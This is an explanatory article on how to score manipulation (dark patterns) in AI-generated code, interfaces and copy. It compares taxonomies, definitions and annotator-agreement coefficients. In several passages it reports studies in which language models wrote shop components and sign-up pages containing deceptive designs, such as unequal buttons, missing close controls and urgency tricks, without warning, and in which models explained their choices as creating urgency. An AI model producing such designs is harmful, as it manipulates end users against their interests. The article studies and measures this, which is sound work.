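# Scoring manipulation in AI-generated code, interfaces and copy: taxonomies, annotator agreement and benchmarks

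## What does it mean to score an artifact for manipulation?

A deceptive design, also called a dark pattern, steers users towards what benefits the provider at the users' expense. Examples include a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to end, and an online shop that adds an extra item to the basket without asking. The steering can be in the layout of a screen, the code behind it, or its copy, meaning text written to sell, persuade or instruct.

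Harry Brignull, a user experience designer, coined "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks that "make you do things that you didn't mean to", and set up a website to raise awareness of them. In deceptive.design's *Types of deceptive pattern*, he recalls choosing memorable names as "a rallying cry", without a rigorous classification behind them. Researchers have since tried to use this campaign vocabulary for counting. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (Baroni, Puska and Pereira, 2026) reports that Brignull has dropped the word "dark" because of its negative associations.

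Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write web pages and sales text. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs write 1,080 components for online shops and found at least one deceptive design in more than half. To produce such a figure, someone has to score each artifact (a finished thing that a model produces for others to use or read) by deciding whether it manipulates, which is harder than it sounds.

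Code can deceive users without their seeing it. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur and colleagues, 2019) describes a plugin for the shop software WooCommerce whose maker advertised that it "will create fake orders of the selected products", so that shoppers would see notices of purchases nobody had made. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) reproduces an interface example, a HuffPost cookie notice that let users consent with one click on "OK" but made them go through seven screens to refuse. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) gives an example of manipulative copy, in which a hotel-booking site leads visitors to think a city's hotels are nearly full when plenty of rooms are available.

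An invented example combines several of these problems. A developer asks a model for a component that lets members cancel their membership. The model returns a dialog with a large green button, "Keep my benefits", and a small grey link below it, "continue to cancel". Between them is the sentence "Members who leave lose their discount for good". The dialog has no close button. Real output comes close to this. One cancellation component that Chen and colleagues collected included a warning that "any promotional pricing you currently enjoy may not be available" to members who later came back, and some of the sign-up pop-ups had no close button.

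### Persuasion, lies and bad usability

According to Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, philosophers who write on manipulation agree that manipulating people means subverting their decision-making. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's capacity to decide, and coercion uses force or threats. If the cancellation dialog listed what membership includes, above two buttons of equal size, it would be persuasion. It could even appeal to emotion. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the European Commission's guidelines on the Act's ban on manipulative AI leave room for emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate. The dialog's green button and grey link give the member no reason to stay and only make the way to leave harder to find.

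The same philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert, which matters for scoring because much deceptive design is in plain view. Confirmshaming, Brignull's name for guilting users into accepting an offer, works on people who can see what the page is doing. A scheme that counts only covert influence will miss it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but sometimes counterproductive proxy for manipulation, which seems about right.

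Lying and deceptive design overlap, but they are not the same thing. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer point out that designs which obstruct users or force an action on them can be entirely truthful. The sentence about the discount is a lie if the company gives returning members their old price. Otherwise it is true, and some members would want to know it before they leave, even if its wording plays on their fear of loss. Nobody can tell from the dialog which case applies, because that depends on the company's pricing policy. Countdown timers pose the same problem. In the 2019 crawl of shopping sites, over 40% of the timers either restarted when they ran out or made no difference to the offer, which nobody could have seen from a screenshot.

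Baroni and colleagues distinguish deceptive patterns from anti-patterns, which are poor design decisions that come from ignorance or inexperience, such as a phone layout stretched across a desktop screen. The missing close control could be an anti-pattern, since the model may just have left it out. Baroni and colleagues treat intention as the key difference, but researchers disagree on this point.

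### Does the designer have to mean it?

Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer collected 19 definitions of dark patterns from research and law, and read eight of them as requiring the designer to intend the effect. They set out four perspectives from which a design might be objectionable, rather than a single definition of their own. These are the welfare of the individual user, the welfare of society, the aims of regulation, and the user's autonomy. Of the four, later work has picked up the individual-welfare perspective, under which an interface counts as a dark pattern if it changes the choice architecture (how a design arranges and presents options) "to benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare".

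That wording doesn't mention intent, although "to benefit" could describe either a purpose or a result. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026), an evaluation of AI companion apps, removes the ambiguity by adding "regardless of designer intent" to its restatement of the definition. On this reading, a design is judged by where it steers people and who gains.

Others think this leaves out the core of the concept. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) make intent to deceive or manipulate central in *DECEPTICON*, a test of how well dark patterns mislead AI agents that browse the web. They argue that intent distinguishes dark patterns from accidental bad design. A widely used definition, quoted in *From Awareness to Action* (2023), also includes intent, describing an interface "carefully crafted with an understanding of human psychology to trick users". This position has some force,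 because calling a design deceptive normally means accusing somebody.

Dropping intent also creates problems, as Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer acknowledge. Testing for harm to the user requires a baseline for how the user would have fared otherwise, and people's preferences are unstable and hard to measure. Critics add that all marketing shapes preferences. Without intent, the requirement that the provider benefit still helps separate deceptive designs from usability problems. A stretched phone layout benefits nobody, so it stays a usability problem. A cancellation dialog without a close control tends to keep members paying, so it can count as deceptive under the welfare definition even if it was an oversight, while on the intent view it is a bug until someone shows otherwise.

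Lawmakers have mostly defined manipulation by its effect rather than the designer's intent. California's privacy statute covers interfaces "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of" impairing choice, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024) states, "Dark patterns are about effect, not intent." The implementing regulation, reproduced in Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent*, treats a business's intent as a factor, but not a decisive one. In the EU, the Digital Services Act refers to practices that distort choice "either on purpose or in effect", in a passage reprinted in Prighter's *Recital 67*. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would ban interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It would apply to every trader with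 an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), though Parliament and Council have yet to take positions. The proposal also lists patterns that it would ban in all circumstances, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026).

Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, all specialists, had coded the California statute as one of eight definitions that require intent. The agency that enforces the law drew the opposite conclusion from the same sentence. Annotators, who assign labels to artifacts, have to get through hundreds of screens.

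The intent view is hard to apply when a model is the designer, because it is unclear whose intent would count. The developer asked for a cancellation component and may never have thought about tricks, and the company that trained the model has not seen the dialog. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Krauß and colleagues in which 20 people had ChatGPT write shop pages, with instructions to make purchases or newsletter sign-ups more likely. Every page contained at least one dark pattern, and the model gave no warning. If a dark pattern requires a person who means to deceive, possibly none of those pages had one, but a shopper would see the same screen either way.

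Intent is one of four axes of manipulation by AI in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), alongside incentives, covertness and harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* cites a definition that does not require a humanlike mind: a system has intent if one can understand it as engaged in a "reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition separates systematic manipulation from chance, but a systematic pattern shows up only across many outputs. Intent in this sense is therefore of little use for labelling a single dialog, though a few hundred dialogs might show that a model has it.

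Chen and colleagues instead asked each model for a design rationale, a written explanation of its own choices, because visuals alone left intent unclear. Two of their three questions, what triggers a component and what users can do with it, elicit facts about behaviour that static HTML and CSS leave open, such as whether a sign-up box appears once a shopper has put something in the cart. A scheme based on effects can use those answers. The third question, why the component looks as it does, elicits motives. Models explained red buttons as a way to "create urgency or excitement to attract clicks and boost sales". If that explanation changes the label, two identical red buttons can get different scores because of text that no shopper will see and that may not describe how the model chose the colour.

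So the effect-based definition is the workable one for generated artifacts. The EU AI Act takes a similar approach. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, its ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques can apply even if neither the provider nor the deployer of a system intended harm, unless the result was incidental and they had taken suitable precautions. The ban also requires likely significant harm, and a lost discount would probably not qualify.

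### The parts of a scoring scheme

A definition does not produce a score by itself. A scoring scheme has five parts, and each forces a decision on whoever builds it.

1. A taxonomy, which is a list of named kinds of deceptive design, often arranged in levels. The builder has to decide what can count at all, and how finely to divide it. If the list has no entry for playing on fear of loss, the sentence about the discount will pass as clean. Chen and colleagues took over an existing list and still had to add a pattern, "no way back", for components that let users go forward but not undo a step.

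2. A codebook, the written rules for when a label applies. How much bigger than the grey link must the green button be? Chen and colleagues wrote a handbook after labelling a first batch, found that their annotators still disagreed a good deal, and went back to refine the definitions. Their rule for "no way back" required that the model had described the component as an overlay on top of other content, since on an ordinary page the browser's back button offers a way out. California's regulation on privacy choices has a rule that is pleasantly easy to apply: the path to the more protective option may not be longer than the path to the other one. An annotator can count the steps.

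3. A unit of analysis, meaning the thing that receives the label: an element, a screen, a whole flow or a sentence. The grey link is harmless alone and suspicious next to the green button. If "continue to cancel" leads to a page with nothing on it but a phone number, only someone who labels the whole flow will find out. Rauh and colleagues went as far as recording entire apps, from first opening to cancelling the subscription, and then checked which notifications arrived after 4 and 25 hours away.

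4. A labelling procedure. Who labels, what do they get to see, and what happens when they disagree? In the shop audit one annotator labelled everything while three others took turns as the second and third pair of eyes. Rauh and colleagues gave each app to two people for most of the work and did not aim for full agreement. They wanted coverage, on the assumption that one person will miss things in a complicated interface. The labeller may also be an LLM judge, a language model that scores the output of another model.

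5. A rule for turning labels into a score. Chen and colleagues kept a pattern only if at least two annotators had marked it in the same component, then reported the share of components with one or more. By that count the cancellation dialog scores the same whether it has one problem or four. Adding up patterns would separate the two cases, and so would weighting by severity, but then somebody has to set the weights.

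### Reliability and validity

A scheme is reliable if different people who apply it to the same artifacts would give the same labels. Researchers usually report this as an agreement coefficient, which measures how far annotators agree beyond chance. A scheme is valid if its labels track manipulation. A scheme can easily be reliable without being valid. For example, annotators would hardly ever disagree when applying the rule "label every dialog that has a green button", but the labels would not track manipulation. Labels that change with the annotator cannot track anything closely, so a valid scheme must also be fairly reliable.

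Agreement among annotators therefore does not establish validity. That takes outside evidence, such as an experiment in which half the members see the suspect dialog and half see a neutral one. Researchers have to choose the neutral dialog and decide how big a difference counts as manipulation. For the neutral dialog, Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer suggest three options: what regulation prescribes or users reasonably expect, the same design without the suspect element, or what a competitor does at the same point. For the size of the difference, they cite a proposal by the legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz to call a design a dark pattern if it more than doubles the rate at which people accept the offer. If 20 of 100 members stay after seeing the neutral dialog and 45 of 100 after the suspect one, then about 25 of those 45 stayed because of the design, so for any one of them the design is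 more likely than not the reason. But an honest and very attractive offer could also double the rate, so researchers also have to find out whether the members who stayed had wanted to.

Testers need two further measures, precision and recall, to evaluate a program that looks for deceptive design. Both compare the program's flags with reference labels, which are human labels that the testers treat as correct.

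Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

Recall = correct flags ÷ all real cases

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 generated dialogs contain a deceptive design, and that a detector flags 250 dialogs, 150 of them correctly. Its precision is 150/250, or 60%, and its recall is 150/200, or 75%. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of artifacts that contain the pattern. If only 40 of the 1,000 dialogs were deceptive, a detector with the same recall and the same false positive rate (one in eight clean dialogs) would catch 30 deceptive dialogs and wrongly flag 120 clean ones. Its precision would fall to 30/150, or 20%.

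Annotators' mistakes in the reference labels distort both figures. If the annotators overlooked the missing close control and marked the cancellation dialog as clean, a detector that correctly flags the dialog for that reason is charged with a false positive, which lowers its precision.

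## Which taxonomies compete, and how do they differ?

Researchers and regulators have published many lists of deceptive designs, and a scoring scheme usually starts from one of them. *Defending Against the Dark Arts* (2023) found 69 types in eight academic lists. The lists mostly cover the same designs but sort them differently: by the trick itself, by the designer's strategy, by the way a design distorts a choice, or by the legal duty it breaches. An annotator who switches lists will often have to label the same screen differently, and sometimes the new list has no label for it.

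### Brignull's list and the five strategies

Brignull built his list from examples he came across or people sent him. It had 11 types when *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (Gray, Kou and colleagues, 2018) reprinted it. Adding confirmshaming made it 12, and a 2023 revision took it to 16. *Integrating Dark Pattern Taxonomies* (Lewis and Vassileva, 2024) says the list captures the essence of the subject but points out that it has no documented method.

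The list has no hierarchy, and its entries are of different kinds. Gray and colleagues complain that it "mixes context, strategy, and outcome". For example, "disguised ad" is a kind of content, while "bait and switch" is a general tactic in which users set out to do one thing and something else happens. Someone who clicks a download button and lands on an advert has encountered both.

For their own taxonomy, Gray and colleagues spent two months collecting 118 examples that people had called dark patterns. Most came from social media (45) and designers' blogs (40), and only four from Brignull's site. They tried to sort them with Brignull's types, ran into overlaps, and started again from the examples. They ended up with five strategies:

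- Nagging interrupts users repeatedly with something they did not come for.
- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be.
- Sneaking hides, disguises or delays relevant information.
- Interface interference favours some actions over others through the look or wording of the interface.
- Forced action makes users do one thing to get access to another.

These categories describe what the designer was trying to do. The 2018 definition of obstruction even includes "the intent to dissuade", which again raises the problem of whose intent counts when a model wrote the code. The evidence is a collection of designs that annoyed people enough to post about them, so it shows the range of tricks but not how common each one is, and it will miss subtle tricks. Interface interference is also a very wide category, covering pre-ticked boxes, fine print, trick questions, and a newsletter pop-up whose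 decline option read "No thanks, I'll have a microwave dinner tonight".

### A list built from shopping sites

*Dark Patterns at Scale* started from a sample of websites instead of complaints. Its crawler visited about 53,000 product pages on 11,000 shopping sites, added products to the cart and continued towards the checkout. Software then grouped similar text, and the researchers read the groups. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites and sorted them into 15 types under seven categories: sneaking, urgency, misdirection, social proof, scarcity, obstruction and forced action.

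Brignull prefers the Mathur et al. taxonomy to his own when he works as an expert witness. In Deceptive Design's *Introducing the Mathur et al. taxonomy*, he calls it practical and strongly evidence-based. Its types describe what is on the page, so annotators can apply them without guessing the designer's motives. For example, a "low-stock message" is any message that only a few items are left.

The crawl analysed only text, so it could not detect tricks that work purely through colour, size or position, and the researchers call their totals a lower bound. It also followed the path shoppers take to a purchase. The taxonomy has no category for nagging and only one type of obstruction, "hard to cancel", so it offers little detail for scoring cancellation dialogs.

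In addition to the types, the researchers defined five characteristics by asking whether a design puts unequal weight or burdens on the choices (asymmetric), hides its own effect from users (covert), creates false beliefs (deceptive), obscures or delays necessary information (hides information), or limits the available choices (restrictive). A countdown timer belongs to the same type whether its deadline is real or fake, but only the fake one is deceptive. The researchers counted 234 of the 1,818 instances as deceptive.

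In 2021, *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* added a sixth characteristic, disparate treatment. According to *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise* (Mildner, Fidel and colleagues, 2025), it was meant to cover patterns from video games, such as letting paying players skip challenges that others must work through. The 2021 paper also reduced the whole literature to two themes: changing users' set of choices and manipulating the information they receive.

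Annotators can apply the characteristics to a trick that nobody has named yet, which they can't do with a list of types. But the characteristics also require more judgement. Whether a design hides its effect depends on what users notice, and an annotator can rarely judge that from a screenshot alone.

### The three-level ontology

Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, set out to merge the competing lists. (Colin Gray led both this project and the 2018 study.) They started with ten taxonomies: Brignull's, four academic ones, and five from official bodies, including the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Adding Brignull's 2023 revision brought the total to eleven sources and 262 entries. The team grouped entries with the same or nearly the same meaning, then arranged the groups by how abstract they were.

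High-level patterns are general strategies that could appear in any medium. Meso-level patterns are more specific approaches to manipulating the user, and each definition states what the user expects and what happens instead. Low-level patterns are concrete techniques tied to something on the screen. For example, the high-level pattern "interface interference" includes the meso-level pattern "manipulating choice architecture", which in turn includes the low-level pattern "false hierarchy", which means making one option more prominent than another that should be its equal.

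The paper's ontology has 64 types according to the abstract and 65 according to the conclusion. One passage breaks the total down into 5 high-level, 25 meso-level and 35 low-level patterns, while others mention 24 meso-level or 34 low-level ones. The diagrams of the ontology contain 5, 25 and 34, so the right figure is 64. The 64-type taxonomy that Baroni and colleagues cite is a different one, by Nie and colleagues.

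Gray's two taxonomies each have five top-level categories, but they differ in one. The ontology moves nagging under forced action and adds "social engineering" as a top-level category, which covers urgency, scarcity claims, social proof and shaming. Results reported "by Gray's five strategies" are therefore ambiguous unless the benchmark gives the year.

The ontology suits generated artifacts better than the 2018 version because Gray and colleagues define dark patterns regardless of the designer's intent. But they count low-stock and high-demand messages only if the claim is misleading or false, which excludes an accurate "only 2 left" that the 2019 shopping list would label. Lewis and Vassileva consider even a genuine time limit manipulative if its purpose is to make people panic.

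Claims on a shop page are harder to judge when a model writes the page, because the shop may not exist yet. "Only 2 left" might be an invented claim or a placeholder that the developer will connect to real stock. Annotators need a rule in the codebook for which to assume.

The ontology is based on the older lists and expert judgement. Gray and colleagues posted draft definitions for the upper two levels to an online community of specialists. More than two dozen people looked at them, and just over ten gave feedback. The team did not have annotators label real screens. They claim only face validity for the definitions, meaning that the definitions look right to people who know the field, and leave formal evaluation to later work.

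### Longer lists and a wider catalogue

The longest list comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns*. They selected 87 relevant papers from 904 search results, followed up the references, and identified 68 types, four more than in an earlier conference version. They describe each type's likely effect on users and the situations where it might occur, and they checked the list by surveying people in industry. But they illustrate only 38 of the types, and they found examples of only 30 in four existing datasets with a total of 5,561 instances. Annotators would have to learn many of the other types from a description.

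In *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2025) wanted categories that a program could recognise in screenshots and that gave more attention to privacy and security. Their "unified" taxonomy has 21 categories, illustrated by 33 use cases. They dropped bait and switch because earlier studies had reported only ten examples, all of which fitted more specific categories. They brought back forced enrolment, but only for screens that offer no way to skip signing up.

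Shi and colleagues also widened some definitions. An earlier detector counted disguised adverts only in the middle of the screen, and they added banners at the top and bottom. Disguised adverts are now their largest category, with 1,287 of 7,044 instances. Widening a definition in this way can raise the measured prevalence of deceptive design even if no interface has changed. Their taxonomy also has no category for fake reviews, which is a serious gap for scoring sales copy.

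The 2026 catalogue by Baroni and colleagues is instead meant to teach designers and users how deceptive patterns work. They analyse patterns on six layers, from the physical signal up to laws, beliefs and culture. Their examples go beyond screens and include a park bench with a metal bar that stops people lying down. This approach raises questions that other lists omit, such as who paid for a design, but an annotator with a piece of generated HTML could answer few of them. The researchers evaluated whether people found the catalogue useful and easy to use, which does not show whether two people would label a design the same way with it.

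### What regulators list

Regulators write categories to fit the laws they enforce, so each list covers only what the law covers. The EDPB's guidelines deal with personal data on social media. Gray and colleagues counted six broad categories and 15 narrower ones in the guidelines, most of which were known patterns under new names. "Skipping", for example, is close to what other taxonomies call sneaking. A few were new, such as the "privacy maze", in which users must go through many pages to reach a setting.

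The EDPB also has a "longer than necessary" pattern, which applies when protecting one's data takes more steps than giving it away. An annotator can check this by counting the steps, as with California's rule on the length of the two paths. California's rules rely more on such tests and a general standard of substantial effect than on a list of named tricks.

The FTC's 2022 staff report is closer to the academic lists, but its definitions often require a false claim. Its "baseless countdown timer" is a fake clock that disappears or resets when it runs out. An annotator looking at a live website has to wait for the timer to run out to check this, but with generated code can often tell from the script. This is one of the few ways in which model output is easier to score than a finished website.

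Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from deceiving or manipulating people through their interfaces. It names three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidance: giving some choices more prominence, asking again for a choice the user has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. Gray and colleagues match the repeated request to nagging. The article covers only platforms, so it would not apply to an ordinary gym's cancellation dialog, even one that closely resembled the examples. It also leaves out practices that EU data protection or unfair-practices law already covers.

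The Digital Fairness Act, still a proposal, would close much of that gap because it is not limited to platforms. Courts would have to decide whether a given screen is on the Act's list of outright bans, and their decisions could give annotators precedents for scoring, of which there are few so far. Gray and colleagues found that decisions usually describe a practice without naming a type. The EU Court of Justice, for example, ruled against pre-ticked consent boxes, which correspond to "bad defaults" in the ontology.

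### Google's proposal

Google's *Unpacking deceptive design* (2025) proposes judging a design by four factors: what the user wanted, what the design was meant to achieve, the mechanism, and the impact on the user. The company surveyed 12,000 adults, 2,000 in each of six European countries. Respondents saw three patterns at a time and picked the most and least acceptable. One group judged general categories, such as "hard to cancel", and the other judged concrete examples, such as a service that takes cancellations only by phone and during limited hours.

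Both groups objected most to patterns that cost people money, and the ranking was similar across the six countries. People often judged a pattern differently depending on how the survey presented it. Google concludes that context and consequences have to count as well as the label. That is a fair criticism of most of the lists above, which give the same label to a pre-selected app icon and a pre-selected subscription.

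Google has an interest in whether a test for manipulation weighs impact. A test that does would excuse many low-stakes prompts, and Google shows users a great many prompts. French regulators have sanctioned Google over cookie banners that made refusing harder than accepting, and several US states have settled with it over dark patterns used to obtain location data. The paper's examples of acceptable design include a pop-up that highlights the option to switch to a new app icon. Its bad examples include an e-reader that refuses a standard book format and a marketplace that favours its own delivery service, both of which probably refer to Google's competitors.

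The proposal is also unfinished as a scoring scheme. A design can be a dark pattern "when some of the following conditions are met", but there is no rule for how many. Two of the four factors, the user's goal and the design's purpose, are not visible in an artifact. The survey is more useful than the framework because a benchmark could use its evidence about which patterns people mind most to set severity weights.

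### One dialog, three sets of labels

The cancellation dialog from the previous section shows how much the choice of taxonomy matters. The table classifies each part of the dialog under three taxonomies, using their written definitions.

| Part of the dialog | Gray and colleagues, 2018 | *Dark Patterns at Scale*, 2019 | Gray and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green button above a small grey link | Interface interference (false hierarchy) | Misdirection (visual interference) | Interface interference (false hierarchy) |
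| Warning about the discount | Interface interference (toying with emotion) | No type fits | Interface interference (emotional or sensory manipulation) |
| No close button | Obstruction, if meant to deter | No type fits | Obstruction (creating barriers) |
| The dialog as an extra step | Obstruction, if meant to deter | Obstruction (hard to cancel), if joining was easier | Obstruction (adding steps), if the step is unnecessary |

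All three lists cover the green button, though under different names, but they differ on the warning. The 2019 list includes confirmshaming, but its definition specifies shame, and this warning relies on fear of loss. Annotators could therefore disagree on whether the label applies, depending on how strictly they read the definition. Whether the 2018 definition covers the missing close button depends on a motive that a model may not have had. The ontology doesn't require that motive, but whether a missing button counts as a barrier is debatable.

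The choice of list doesn't affect this dialog's result if the score is the share of artifacts with at least one pattern, because the button counts as a pattern under all three. If the score is the number of patterns, the dialog gets one point under the 2019 list, two under the 2018 list and three under the ontology, not counting the conditional entries. The choice of taxonomy alone could therefore make a model look three times as manipulative.

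The 2019 characteristics cover some of what the 2019 types miss. The two choices are clearly asymmetric, and the missing close button restricts what the member can do. Whether the warning is deceptive still depends on the company's pricing policy.

### Does merging remove overlap?

Merging lists removes duplicate names. It cut 262 entries to 64, so "skipping" and "sneaking" no longer appear as separate discoveries. Overlap between concepts is harder to remove, and the ontology still has a lot of it.

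The taxonomy lists "hiding information" under sneaking and "hidden information" under interface interference. The first includes delaying information until later in the process, and the second covers disguising it or making it seem irrelevant, so a fee in pale grey print on the last page fits both. "High demand" comes under scarcity and popularity claims but "low stock" comes under social proof, so a banner reading "selling fast, only 2 left" belongs to two branches. The microwave-dinner link is both confirmshaming and emotional manipulation, which have different top-level parents.

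Gray and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mappings were not clear-cut. When they tried to fit in later research on social media, they found that "engaging strategies", which keep people occupied for as long as possible, belonged partly under forced action and partly under social engineering.

Lewis and Vassileva used network analysis to address overlap in existing taxonomies. They drew the taxonomies as a graph in which each node is a pattern, with an arrow to every other pattern it uses. They then ran an algorithm to find communities, which are groups of nodes with many links to each other and few to the rest. After merging patterns that seemed to be the same and repeating the process, they had ten communities around four main patterns: information hiding, deceptive information, misleading information and forced action. Information hiding had the most incoming links, 27, which means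 more patterns use it than use any other.

The clusters were not very stable. The number of communities often changed between runs, so the researchers ran the algorithm five times and took the most frequent number. They were still finding patterns to merge when they stopped, and they describe one of the ten communities, "lack of options", as quite similar to the forced action community. The map is a good guide to which categories annotators are likely to confuse, but it doesn't separate the ten categories cleanly. It was also built from what other researchers had written about patterns, not from how patterns occur together on real screens.

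The remaining overlap probably comes from the designs themselves. Brignull observes in Deceptive Design that companies combine tricks opportunistically and keep whatever works. A scheme can let annotators give one element several labels, or it can set a rule for which label takes precedence. When Shi and colleagues dropped bait and switch, they in effect chose the rule that a specific category takes precedence over a general one. Either approach works if the codebook states it explicitly. Otherwise, annotators who see the same problem can label it differently, which is then recorded as disagreement.

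Merging taxonomies has not reduced the number of competing lists. Lewis and Vassileva describe an "endless cycle of splitting and joining dark pattern types", and their own synthesis continues that cycle.

### Few broad categories or many narrow ones?

Broad categories stay useful for longer as interfaces change. "Obstruction" made sense for phone menus and will make sense for future interfaces, while "sneak into basket" applies only where there is a shopping basket. Broad categories also give annotators fewer boundaries to disagree about, although whether they actually agree more needs to be measured. But broad categories are vague. A developer learns very little about what to fix from the label "interface interference", and Gray and colleagues report that software has great difficulty detecting high-level patterns because they take interpretation.

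Narrow categories are concrete enough to detect and repair, but many have very few examples. In Shi and colleagues' data, the seven rarest of the 21 categories account for 203 of 7,044 instances, or just under 3%. A benchmark with 1,000 labelled instances and the same mix would have about 29 examples in those seven categories, an average of four each, which is too few to estimate how well a detector recognises each pattern. The problem would be worse with 68 categories.

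Narrow lists also miss some manipulative patterns. Chen and colleagues had to create a new category, "no way back", for their shop components. Gray and colleagues had to extend their ontology as soon as they compared it with a study of Japanese apps, which had found interfaces that switched to a language users could not read.

Labelling narrow types and reporting broad categories, as the ontology's levels allow, is a workable compromise only if all the taxonomies group the narrow types the same way, and they don't. Confirmshaming comes under misdirection in the 2019 shopping-site list and social engineering in the 2024 ontology, while the 2018 study put shaming text under interface interference. If a model wrote 100 pop-ups whose only flaw was a shaming decline link, its rate of interface interference would be 100% under the 2018 scheme and could be zero under the 2024 one.

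The best starting point for generated web pages looks to be the ontology's low-level patterns, excluding those that apply only to games or robots. They need an "other" category for new tricks and the five characteristics from 2019 as a second set of labels. Benchmark builders should publish the narrow labels for every artifact along with the totals, so that researchers who prefer another grouping can recalculate the rates without relabelling everything.

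## How is agreement between annotators measured, and what can the numbers hide?

Suppose two annotators mark whether each of the same 100 generated cancellation dialogs contains a deceptive design, and they agree on 90. Whether that is a good result depends on how many matches would be expected by chance, which the usual agreement coefficients estimate in different ways.

### The formulas

Percent agreement ignores luck altogether:

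Pₒ = matches ÷ N

Pₒ is the observed agreement and N is the number of artifacts. Two annotators who answer yes/no questions by tossing coins will agree about half the time, and two who almost always say yes will agree on nearly every question. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) therefore recommends coefficients that correct for chance agreement.

Cohen's kappa does this for two annotators:

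κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, p₁ is the share of artifacts that the first annotator marked yes, and p₂ is the second annotator's share. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. With more than two categories, Pₑ is the product of the two annotators' shares for each category, summed over all categories.

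Fleiss' kappa handles three or more annotators. It uses the same formula for κ, but different ingredients:

Pₒ = the average over all artifacts of [y(y − 1) + (n − y)(n − y − 1)] ÷ [n(n − 1)]

Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)²

Here n is the number of annotators per artifact, y is the number who marked the artifact yes, and p is the share of all labels that are yes. The first line gives the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two of three annotators say yes, one of the three pairs agrees, so the artifact contributes 1/3.

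Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from the annotators' pooled label frequencies, while Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own frequencies. Cohen's is therefore slightly higher when one annotator is strict and the other lenient. Artstein and Poesio prefer pooling for testing a codebook because the aim is to predict how other annotators would apply it, but they note that the difference is usually small.

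Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between labels that different annotators gave to the same artifact. Dₑ is the average distance between any two labels in the whole data set. For yes/no labels the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for redacting documents, gives a form that allows the number of annotators to vary between items:

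Dₒ = (1 ÷ M) × Σ [2yz ÷ (m − 1)]

Dₑ = 2YZ ÷ [M(M − 1)]

Σ sums over all artifacts with at least two labels. Each artifact has m labels, y of them yes and z no, and M, Y and Z are the same counts for the whole data set. The derivation in Artstein and Poesio shows that alpha for two annotators is closer to the pooled version of kappa than to Cohen's kappa, and differs from the pooled version only by a correction for small samples. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing a coefficient, instead equates it with Cohen's kappa.

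Gwet's AC1 also uses the formula for κ, with another estimate of chance:

Pₑ = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) ÷ (K − 1)

K is the number of categories, pₖ is the share of all labels that fall in category k, and Σ sums over the categories. For yes/no labels, the formula becomes 2p(1 − p). *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that the result is never more than 0.5.

### The prevalence effect

Suppose the two annotators both said yes to 45 dialogs, both said no to another 45, and disagreed on 10, with each saying yes to five of those. Each annotator then said yes to half the dialogs, so Pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.80.

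Now suppose deceptive design is much more common. Both annotators say yes to 85 dialogs and no to 5. They again disagree on 10, each saying yes to 5 of them. Each has marked 90% yes, so Pₑ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44. For AC1, Pₑ is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which gives (0.90 − 0.18) ÷ 0.82 = 0.88.

| | 45 yes, 45 no, 10 split | 85 yes, 5 no, 10 split |
|---|---|---|
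| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Many researchers call this the kappa paradox and blame the formula for the low value. Artstein and Poesio defend the value, arguing that reliability means being able to tell categories apart. When nearly every item is a yes, they argue, this depends on whether annotators agree on the few that are not. In the second case, each annotator labeled ten dialogs clean, but only five were the same. That is good reason to distrust the labels for identifying clean dialogs, but it might not matter much for estimating the overall rate of deceptive design, which both annotators put at 90%.

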